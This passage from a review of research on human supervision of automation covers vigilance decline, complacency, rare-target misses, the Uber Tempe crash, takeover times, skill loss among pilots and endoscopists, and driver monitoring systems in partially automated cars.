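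How much a lapse matters depends on how long it lasts compared with the time available. In Tempe, the operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. Attention that dips for a tenth of a second several times a second would have taken up very little of that time, but a five-second look at a phone used up all of it. The evidence about daydreams and microsleeps is therefore highly relevant to monitoring a car, while the evidence about neural rhythms, which Sharpe and Tyndall put under the same heading, is nearly irrelevant.

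Their practical evidence is better suited to the question. They cite studies in which trained lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience. These studies support the claim that monitoring quickly becomes unreliable. They also cite an NTSB analysis in which failures of vigilance contributed to about 20% of aviation incidents. That figure can't show how often monitoring fails, because it leaves out cases where a pilot noticed a problem and no incident followed.

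### Doubts about the laboratory

Peter Hancock, who studies human factors, has suggested that laboratory experiments create the decrement they are meant to measure. Someone made to stare at a pointer for two hours, with no reason to care about it, may behave quite differently from people at work, who move around, talk and decide for themselves when to look closely. Psychologists also don't always find a decrement in the laboratory, and the smooth curve that appears in group averages fits few individuals well.

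*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers the claim that the decrement exists only in laboratories by citing similar declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. That is a fair reply, but Hancock's point about imposed watching applies to many of those studies too, since an experimenter still tells people what to watch and for how long. In a job with more variety, performance may stay steady without ever being good, as it did for Casner and Schooler's pilots.

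### Tesla drivers on real roads

The strongest evidence that people can keep watching when little happens seems to come from drivers in their own cars. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used cameras and vehicle data to study how drivers supervised Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged, looked for "tricky situations", in which something on the road could have led to a crash, and judged whether the driver had responded in time.

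According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, the driver acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of about 8,700 tricky situations and responded quickly once it had developed in 4.5%. The other 4.9% fell into neither group. The researchers found no slow responses or missed hazards, and concluded that these drivers remained "functionally vigilant".

Functional vigilance is a sensible thing to measure because it includes a driver's choice of when to use Autopilot, a choice that laboratory observers don't have. A driver who switches it off before a confusing junction has dealt with the risk without needing quick reactions.

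However, the researchers started from disengagements, which is a serious problem. A driver who failed to notice a hazard would often not have taken over, so there would be no disengagement to examine. This is like studying only the moments around each button press in Mackworth's test, which would leave out signals the observers missed. The zero in the results is therefore weak evidence that drivers missed nothing. The researchers also judged by eye whether a response was timely, although several of them had to agree.

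Most of the published criticism was about who took part. Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, pointed out that the wider MIT project recruited Tesla owners through online forums and word of mouth, and that many might want Autopilot to look safe. Other participants borrowed cars from MIT after the researchers checked their driving records and gave them more training than a buyer gets. Niedermeyer admits to a poor opinion of Fridman, who had blocked him on Twitter, and offers no evidence that any driver behaved differently for the cameras. But volunteers who know they are being filmed are probably more careful than average. Fridman and colleagues themselves warned against applying the results to all drivers or to longer periods of use.

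Autonocast's *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, from a podcast that Niedermeyer co-hosts, objects that the study's finding goes against all the earlier research. That alone is a reason to check the study, but not to reject it. A later analysis of MIT data on 290 disengagements does give a reason for doubt, because it found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on (Loveday, 2021, *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*).

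The sample was also small for judging rare disasters. Drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) with Autopilot on, and nobody crashed. Ford's customers drove nearly 9,000 times as far with BlueCruise, so drivers no more attentive than Ford's would most likely have completed the MIT study without a fatal crash too.

Those 112,500 miles also included about 8,700 tricky situations, or one every 13 miles, which is roughly one every 12 minutes on a motorway. Fridman and colleagues thought that Autopilot's frequent mistakes might have helped keep drivers alert, because they learned where it went wrong and expected trouble there.

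## Whether more reliable automation gets worse monitoring

If Autopilot's mistakes did help keep the drivers in the MIT study alert, a better Autopilot would make drivers less attentive, and every improvement would reduce the protection they provide. Experiments give this idea fair support. There is much less evidence that monitoring gets bad enough to cancel the improvement, and worse monitoring usually can't cancel a large one.

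### Steady and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

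For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the changing routine were detecting roughly four-fifths of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant one were detecting only about a third. The researchers called this poorer detection automation-induced complacency.

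The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some people in the steady condition had an automated routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions throughout. The result therefore shows that people check less when a machine keeps behaving in the same way, not that they check less when it is more reliable. For that second claim, the NTSB report on the Tempe crash relies on a 1982 book by Davies and Parasuraman. Even the better routine in the experiment missed one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record for an autopilot, so the results also come from automation much less reliable than most products on sale.

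In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So people could see the failures, but they missed them when they also had steering and fuel to look at.

This result seems to contradict the experiments in which people with nothing else to do got worse at watching. But the sessions here lasted only half an hour, and malfunctions came often enough to keep people busy. The result is also less reassuring because people monitoring automation outside the lab find themselves a second task. Uber's operator in Tempe followed a television show, and Google's volunteers texted or put on make-up, though neither company had asked them to.

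### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman later reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). On their account, complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The automated task seems to need little attention, so the person gives more to the others. The person need not be lazy, or even aware of doing this.

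Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if the account is right, since practice with a reliable machine mostly gives people more experience of it working. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or do nothing because it has raised no alarm. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. The review treats the two problems as overlapping, with attention central to both.

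*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a connectionist computer model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the links between them. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between steady and changing reliability. This doesn't show that people learn in the same way, but it suggests that complacency can come from ordinary learning, without any special attitude towards machines.

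### Why people miss rare targets

People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no automation to rely on. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered pictures for a target. When half the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

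The number of missed targets still falls. In 10,000 pictures, a prevalence of 50% means 5,000 targets, of which people would miss 350. At 1% there are 100 targets, and people would miss 30, about a twelfth as many. The total falls because targets are 50 times as rare, while people are only about four times as likely to miss each one.

In signal detection terms, low prevalence mainly shifts the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, low prevalence made people 1.8 standard deviations more cautious about reporting a target, with no reliable change in their sensitivity. That average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that journals published the more dramatic results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable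 data. The direction looks secure, because the likely results of future studies were calculated to range from a small shift to a huge one, all toward more caution.

People also have to decide when to stop searching. Caruso and colleagues favour an explanation with a separate threshold for stopping, so someone who expects to find nothing may give up before looking properly. Some misses may even be slips of the hand by people who have pressed "no target" so often that they press it automatically.

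Telling people after each picture whether they had been right made the shift in criterion larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing there, so people learn how rare targets are. In one of the studies that Caruso and colleagues cite, people looked for road hazards, and the prevalence effect appeared only when they got feedback. A driver supervising a reliable car gets similar feedback all the time. Whenever the driver wonders whether the car has noticed a lorry, waits, and sees the car slow down, the driver learns that waiting was right.

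Searching a picture still differs from monitoring. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a hazard on the road may be visible for only a few seconds. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments closer to monitoring, in which people searched without a break for several minutes. When targets were rare, people responded to them more slowly and missed more of them, but raised no fewer false alarms. Greater caution about reporting targets should have reduced false alarms too, so caution may not fully explain the effect in continuous search. However, there were few false alarms overall, so a small reduction would have been hard to detect.

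*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. These professionals look for targets that are rarer than those in most laboratory studies. In North American breast screening, for example, about three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

### When a worse monitor cancels a better machine

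Another example with invented numbers extends the earlier illustration of uncaught failures. If a machine fails once in 1,000 operations and its monitor catches 90% of the failures, an average of one failure gets through per 10,000 operations. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable and the monitor relaxes and catches only 30%, an average of 0.7 failures get through per 10,000 operations. The machine and monitor together are still safer, even though the monitor misses seven times as large a share of the failures.

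More generally, suppose the machine becomes *k* times as reliable, while the share of failures the monitor catches changes from *p* to *q*. Fewer failures get through as long as

1 − *q* < *k*(1 − *p*)

For a monitor who used to catch 90%, this gives a minimum that they have to keep catching if the improvement is to do any good:

| The machine becomes | The monitor must still catch more than |
|---|---|
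| Twice as reliable | 80% |
| Five times as reliable | 50% |
| Ten times as reliable | 0% |

If the machine became ten times as reliable, the monitor could miss every failure and no more would get through than before. A modest improvement, however, can make things worse. If the machine becomes only twice as reliable and the monitor catches 70% of failures instead of 90%, the machine fails five times in 10,000 operations and 1.5 failures get through, compared with one originally.

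A drop in monitoring also does more harm when the monitor starts out excellent. Someone who caught 99% of the original ten failures would let 0.1 through on average. If the machine became ten times as reliable but the monitor then caught only 30% of failures, 0.7 would get through, seven times as many. But 99% is optimistic for drivers, since even fresh drivers in the Rice University experiments caught at best about 88% of hazards.

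So it matters how steeply detection falls as items become rarer. The worst figures come from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

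At the edges of those two ranges, the drop in detection is big enough to cancel the benefit of the item being rarer. If an item appears 100 times in 10,000 and players miss 8% of them, they miss 8. If it appears 15 times and they miss 73%, they miss about 11. This calculation is rough, because the percentages are averages over many items and most items were not at the edges, but it shows that a real drop in detection can roughly offset the drop in frequency. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

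Rarity in the game meant how seldom each particular item appeared. A monitor can therefore have a good overall record and still miss nearly all failures of one kind. Engineers tend to fix common failures first, so those that remain in a mature machine may be mostly of kinds its monitors have never seen.

The invented example also assumes that people use the better machine no more than the old one. If they use it ten times as much, seven failures get through instead of one. Whether that is worse overall depends on what they would otherwise have been doing, since people also have accidents when they drive by hand.

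### When the machine does more of the job

Reliability is how rarely a machine fails. Researchers have also studied what happens when a machine does more of the work, which they call a higher degree of automation. Software that recommends which of two converging planes should turn has a higher degree of automation than software that only shows an air traffic controller that their paths converge. Software that sends the instruction by itself has a degree that is higher still.

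Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments on degrees of automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better while it worked, and their workload tended to fall. When it failed, they performed worse than people who had been doing more of the job themselves. They also had poorer situation awareness. These losses were most likely when the automation chose what to do rather than only analysing information. Wickens and others call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

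That boundary is encouraging for supporters of active engagement because it suggests that a machine can do a lot of the detection and calculation without much harm, as long as a person still makes the decision.

But Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold outside simplified laboratory tasks. They tested it with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the trade-off, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

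Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. They accepted that the control-room study had found no effect but denied that it had properly tested their claim, which is that automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a test of that claim has to include automation that clearly helps and then make it fail.

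The claim that people monitor more reliable automation less well is reasonably well supported in simplified tasks but unproven in control rooms. Operators there have procedures, alarms, colleagues and emergency training, any of which might reduce the effect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too, which is a reason to expect some decline in monitoring. But nobody has shown how large that decline is, so a designer who applies the laboratory effect size to a nuclear plant is guessing.

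### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long glances at her phone "a typical effect of automation complacency". The record of the crash shows what she was supposed to catch:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
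| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to expect them. As a result, the car gave the operator no warning until the last fifth of a second, although its sensors had been detecting the pedestrian for more than five seconds.

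Uber had removed several safeguards that might have helped. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo calculated that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber had also taken the second employee out of the car after a tablet made it easier to log events, and this let the company put more cars on the road. The NTSB thought the second employee had helped keep watch and had reminded the driver of her role.

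The operator put her phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before setting out, and the show was streaming before the car reached a public road, so she did not lose interest gradually during the drive. Her 73 earlier runs may have taught her that she could get away with not watching, which would fit the usual account of complacency. But she may also have been someone who used her phone in any car, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

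She was still monitoring the car some of the time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she took control. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She looked back at the road between glances, but she looked away for too long at a time given the car's speed.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of drug use.

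Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber had put a second employee back in its test cars and had kept Volvo's systems switched on. It had also changed its software. In the company's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

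### Whether checking less is a mistake

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove this. A person with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails, even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked.

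For slow failures, this is a fairly simple calculation. Suppose a failure lasts until someone finds it. The monitor checks every *T* hours, and each check costs *c* in time and effort. The machine fails λ times an hour on average, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *k*. On average a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks, so the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

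This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*). If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the best interval grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Someone who rightly checked every ten minutes should now check about every 32 minutes. Each failure then lasts about three times as long, but failures are a tenth as frequent, so the total time spent in undetected failure falls by about two-thirds. By this standard, checking a third as often is a good use of attention, but stopping altogether is a mistake.

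The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 looks like a mistake of this kind. Its satellite navigation lost the signal from its antenna and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers kept plotting those positions for more than a day, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The ship had a second, independent navigation system, so comparing the two now and then would have taken almost no effort.

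A car at speed is different because the driver may have only seconds to respond to a failure. The Tempe operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking, so someone looking carefully every five seconds could still have seen the pedestrian too late. A driver has to watch nearly all the time or accept missing many failures, and whether constant watching is worth the effort depends on how reliable the car is.

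Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fatal crash costs society $10 million. If an unmonitored car would cause one every 10,000 hours, perfect monitoring is worth $1,000 an hour, and catching half the failures is still worth $500. Letting your attention drift in that car is clearly a mistake. If the car would cause a fatal crash only once in a million hours, perfect monitoring is worth $10 an hour. Many people would refuse to watch a motorway for that wage, and it is hard to call them unreasonable.

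Drivers can't tell from experience which of these cars they have, because even the more dangerous one would fail only about once in 27 years for someone who commutes an hour a day.

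## Whether a person can take back control in time

Noticing a failure helps only if the person can still do something about it. A driver who has been watching a car steer itself has to take over while it is moving, perhaps within a few seconds. Researchers have timed such takeovers with thousands of volunteers, but mostly in simulators and mostly with a warning that told the driver when to start.

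### From noticing to steering

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message. It approaches a broken-down lorry that its software has not recognised. To avoid a crash, the driver has to:

1. notice that something is wrong
2. look up at the road
3. understand that the lorry is stationary and the car isn't slowing down
4. choose between braking and changing lanes
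5. act, which may mean putting the phone down first
6. stabilise the car, so that it ends up in a lane at a safe speed.

The stages can overlap. A driver may grab the wheel at a beep and only then look for the reason, so hands on the wheel don't show that the driver is in control.

The usual measurements leave out the last stage of taking over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time, which it defines as the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver intervenes. Many of the studies stopped timing once the driver had turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver who swerved into the next lane without looking would therefore be recorded as taking over quickly. In several of the studies, drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered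 dangerously hard.

### What the takeover studies found

The 129 studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The range is wide partly because the studies gave drivers different tasks. In one study, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for an obvious red stop sign. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time tend to use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have been faster.

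Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
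| Hearing a warning instead of only seeing one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that moving the arms back to the controls is a slow part of taking back control, which would help explain this effect.

The average time drivers take to regain control is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because many drivers need longer. Drivers' times also tended to vary more where the average was higher. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't establish how much warning is safe.

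### How far the car travels

At 75 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in three seconds. If the driver brakes hard, at 9 metres per second squared, the car needs another 62 metres to stop. A driver who needs three seconds to take over must start doing so while a stationary lorry is still more than 160 metres away to avoid hitting it. A driver holding a phone takes 1.33 seconds longer, which adds about 45 metres.

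According to two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, less than seven seconds' warning is too short for a fully distracted driver to take back control, and ten seconds is adequate. At 75 mph a car travels 335 metres in ten seconds, so to give that much warning it must either detect the problem from that far away or start slowing down by itself.

### Taking over without a rush

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers with no emergency. They had 26 people drive at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a second task. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The slowest would have covered half a mile in that time. Drivers with a second task were slower on the whole, and their times varied more.

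Stanton said in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers should allow for the full range of takeover times, not just the mean or median. That is sensible for a routine handover, such as one before a motorway exit, because the car can keep driving until the person is ready. The experiment may still overstate how ready drivers would be in ordinary use, because requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, which left drivers little time to stop thinking about driving.

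### When nothing warns the driver

A person supervising partial automation often has to notice a failure without a warning, because the software can't warn about a mistake it hasn't detected. Takeover times measured after a warning leave out the hardest part of this job, which is noticing the failure. A driver may never notice that the car has misread the road. One who notices after four seconds and needs two more to act takes six seconds to take over.

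The averages also leave out some of the worst performances, because a participant who never reacted had no reaction time to include. People who volunteer for a driving experiment probably expect something to happen, especially once it has happened before, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part under more than one condition. An owner whose car has steered correctly for six months has much less reason to be ready.

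When researchers tested takeovers with and without a warning in the same experiment, the warning made drivers about 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the experiments, however, takeovers without a warning had the shorter mean time, 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from takeovers without a warning, and their mean was probably shorter because those experiments more often involved partial automation, in which drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

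Even those 34 averages measured responses to a definite event outside the car. We can learn little from them about responses to a failure with no obvious beginning, such as a car that drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane.

### Slow to decide

Physical readiness is only part of the problem. In the 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people navigated with help from an expert system, software that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the system failed, they did not have to find any pedals, but those with poor situation awareness were still slower to decide.

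Endsley and Kiris also varied how much control people had while the system was working. The level of control made a large difference to how much awareness they lost, which supports keeping people actively engaged. But the experiment measured delays in navigation decisions, so it can't be used to estimate how many seconds an engaged driver would save on a motorway.

Keeping people involved may also worsen their performance while the machine is working. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids that automated a supervisory task to different degrees. People did better with automated help than without it, on both the main task and a second one. A designer who removes some of that help to prepare people for a rare failure has to weigh the benefit against the extra mistakes they may make the rest of the time.

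### What pilots forget

People who rarely do a job by hand may also forget how. In a 1971 study, pilots learned instrument flying and then didn't fly for four months. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where the plane was.

Airline pilots fly often, but automation now does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off to see which skills they had kept.

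The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though only two said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which tells pilots what control movements to make, turned off. When they flew arrivals that way, they went off course on one of 48 assignments. They were a little less accurate with speed and altitude than when the autopilot was on, but the differences could have been due to chance.

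The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead of the flight computer. None of them practised this, and only one finished the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the radio equipment, but they made serious errors when they didn't check the chart or work out what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture needed for this is "flat-out intellectual work".

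Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic alerts and made some instruments fail. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. Five never checked it against the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times. Nearly all the pilots had noticed the problem, but they had more trouble working out what it meant and deciding how to respond.

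Pilots whose minds wandered more during the sessions also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does, and lose them when they stop paying attention. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and a pilot who finds navigation difficult might also find it harder to concentrate. The study didn't have the pilots' earlier scores or a comparison group who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. As in Casner and Schooler's experiment, the other pilot had instructions not to help.

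These results suggest that, for drivers, losing the ability to anticipate hazards may be a bigger concern than losing the ability to steer. Someone whose car has driven itself for years may still steer well but be slower to see that a van is about to pull out.

### Doctors without their AI

A study of colonoscopy in Poland seemed to show experienced doctors getting worse within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

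The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall is large, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. That freed up appointments, and the centres carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, with more patients from the waiting list. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

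Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the rate before doctors had the software, though that difference could be chance. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, as randomised trials suggest, the rate should have gone up. Perhaps the AI made doctors less careful even while they were using it, but a change in the patients or the workload would also explain the lower rate.

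In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes such evidence as a signal that calls for further study. Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, also told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

A Norwegian trial that ran from late 2021 to mid-2025 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI and showed no significant loss or gain afterwards.

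In the Polish study, doctors working without AI were still using it on other days, while the doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to having help rather than lost their skill. The Polish conditions are more relevant to sudden takeovers, because a driver whose automation fails doesn't get months of manual practice before having to take over.

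The results may conflict less than they seem to. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were an estimated 0.93 times their odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A 15 or 20% decline in the odds would fit both studies, but so far only the Polish one is evidence of any decline.

### Failures that leave enough time

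A person can prevent harm if they can notice the failure, take over and put things right before the harm occurs. A driver at 75 mph who can first see a stationary lorry from 250 metres away needs 62 metres to stop under hard braking. They therefore have only about 5.6 seconds to notice the lorry, understand what is happening and begin braking.

Suppose a valve sticks in a chemical plant and a tank will overflow in 20 minutes. An operator who checks the level every five minutes and needs two minutes to close another valve has plenty of time, even if they occasionally miss a check. The objection that people take over too slowly is weak here.

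The argument also has less force when a person can pause the work. A nurse who doubts the volume in a syringe can put it down and measure again, and a doctor can hold the camera still for a second look. A driverless car that has stopped somewhere safe can wait for a remote operator. In these cases a slow response causes a delay rather than an accident. But pausing helps only if waiting is safe and somebody realises there is a reason to pause, and a doctor won't stop for an adenoma that neither they nor the software has seen.

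Some handovers on the road leave enough time too. A car that can drive itself only on motorways can use its map to alert the driver a minute before the exit. In the study with the 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Someone three standard deviations slower than average would have needed about 48 seconds. The car still needs a safe way to stop if the driver is asleep, but few drivers who are awake should run out of time. The car can't give the same notice of a lorry that it hasn't recognised.

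A failure can also develop slowly and still be an emergency by the time a person has to take over, as the loss of engine power was on the China Airlines 747. Detecting a failure earlier gives people more time to respond. For cars, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect hazards from farther away, or cars that warn each other of hazards.

More time to take over helps less if the person no longer knows what to do. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the 747 simulator than the others, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar faults. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, including on computer-based simulators, and check the automation more actively during flights. They say it isn't clear whether people can get better at monitoring a system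 that rarely fails.

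## Whether design can keep a monitor attentive

Practice may do little to make people better monitors, but designers can change the task or build a system that detects when the person stops paying attention. Carmakers have mostly built detection systems. Both of the Fords that hit stationary vehicles in 2024 had a driver-facing camera, and its software rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before each crash.

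### Six kinds of remedy

Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted researchers' proposals into six groups. The table gives an example of each, with the results they describe:

| Approach | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the monitoring role | Skip partial automation | No monitor to test |
| Reduce the amount of monitoring | Return control to the person at intervals | Better monitoring afterwards |
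| Change how the role feels | Let the driver and the car steer together | Safer, steadier driving in a simulator |
| Train, select or reward people | Award points for good behaviour | More cooperative driving in a simulator |
| Help people understand the automation | Show clearly when it has failed | Mostly advice drawn from drivers' mistakes |
| Tie the display to the surroundings | Replace fixed icons with a more natural display | Better vigilance in a simulator |

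Cabrall and colleagues then searched for publications on keeping people attentive in supervisory jobs and had three raters classify the 34 that qualified. About 70% or more recommended helping people understand the automation or tying displays to the surroundings. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role. That low figure is weak evidence against avoiding it, because people who write about keeping supervisors attentive have usually accepted that there will be supervisors. Recommendations were also counted whether or not anyone had shown that they work. Only two of the publications were about cars, and all three raters agreed on the main approach for just six of the 34.

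Among companies that had chosen to skip the middle levels of automation, Cabrall and colleagues named Waymo and Ford. Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021.

### How a car checks on its driver

Driver monitoring systems fall outside the six groups because they react after the driver has stopped paying attention. The older kind measures torque, the twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. In about 2017, when a Tesla driver let go of the wheel, the car displayed a message to hold it. The car beeped 15 seconds later and again at 25 seconds. At 30 seconds it began to slow down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

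Torque on the steering wheel is poor evidence of attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film, or hang a weight from the wheel. Measuring torque doesn't guarantee that drivers will hold the wheel for long, either. Before a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total.

A camera measures something closer to attention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how the system worked in the two Fords:

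1. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the instrument panel or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, gets the chime only after three more seconds.
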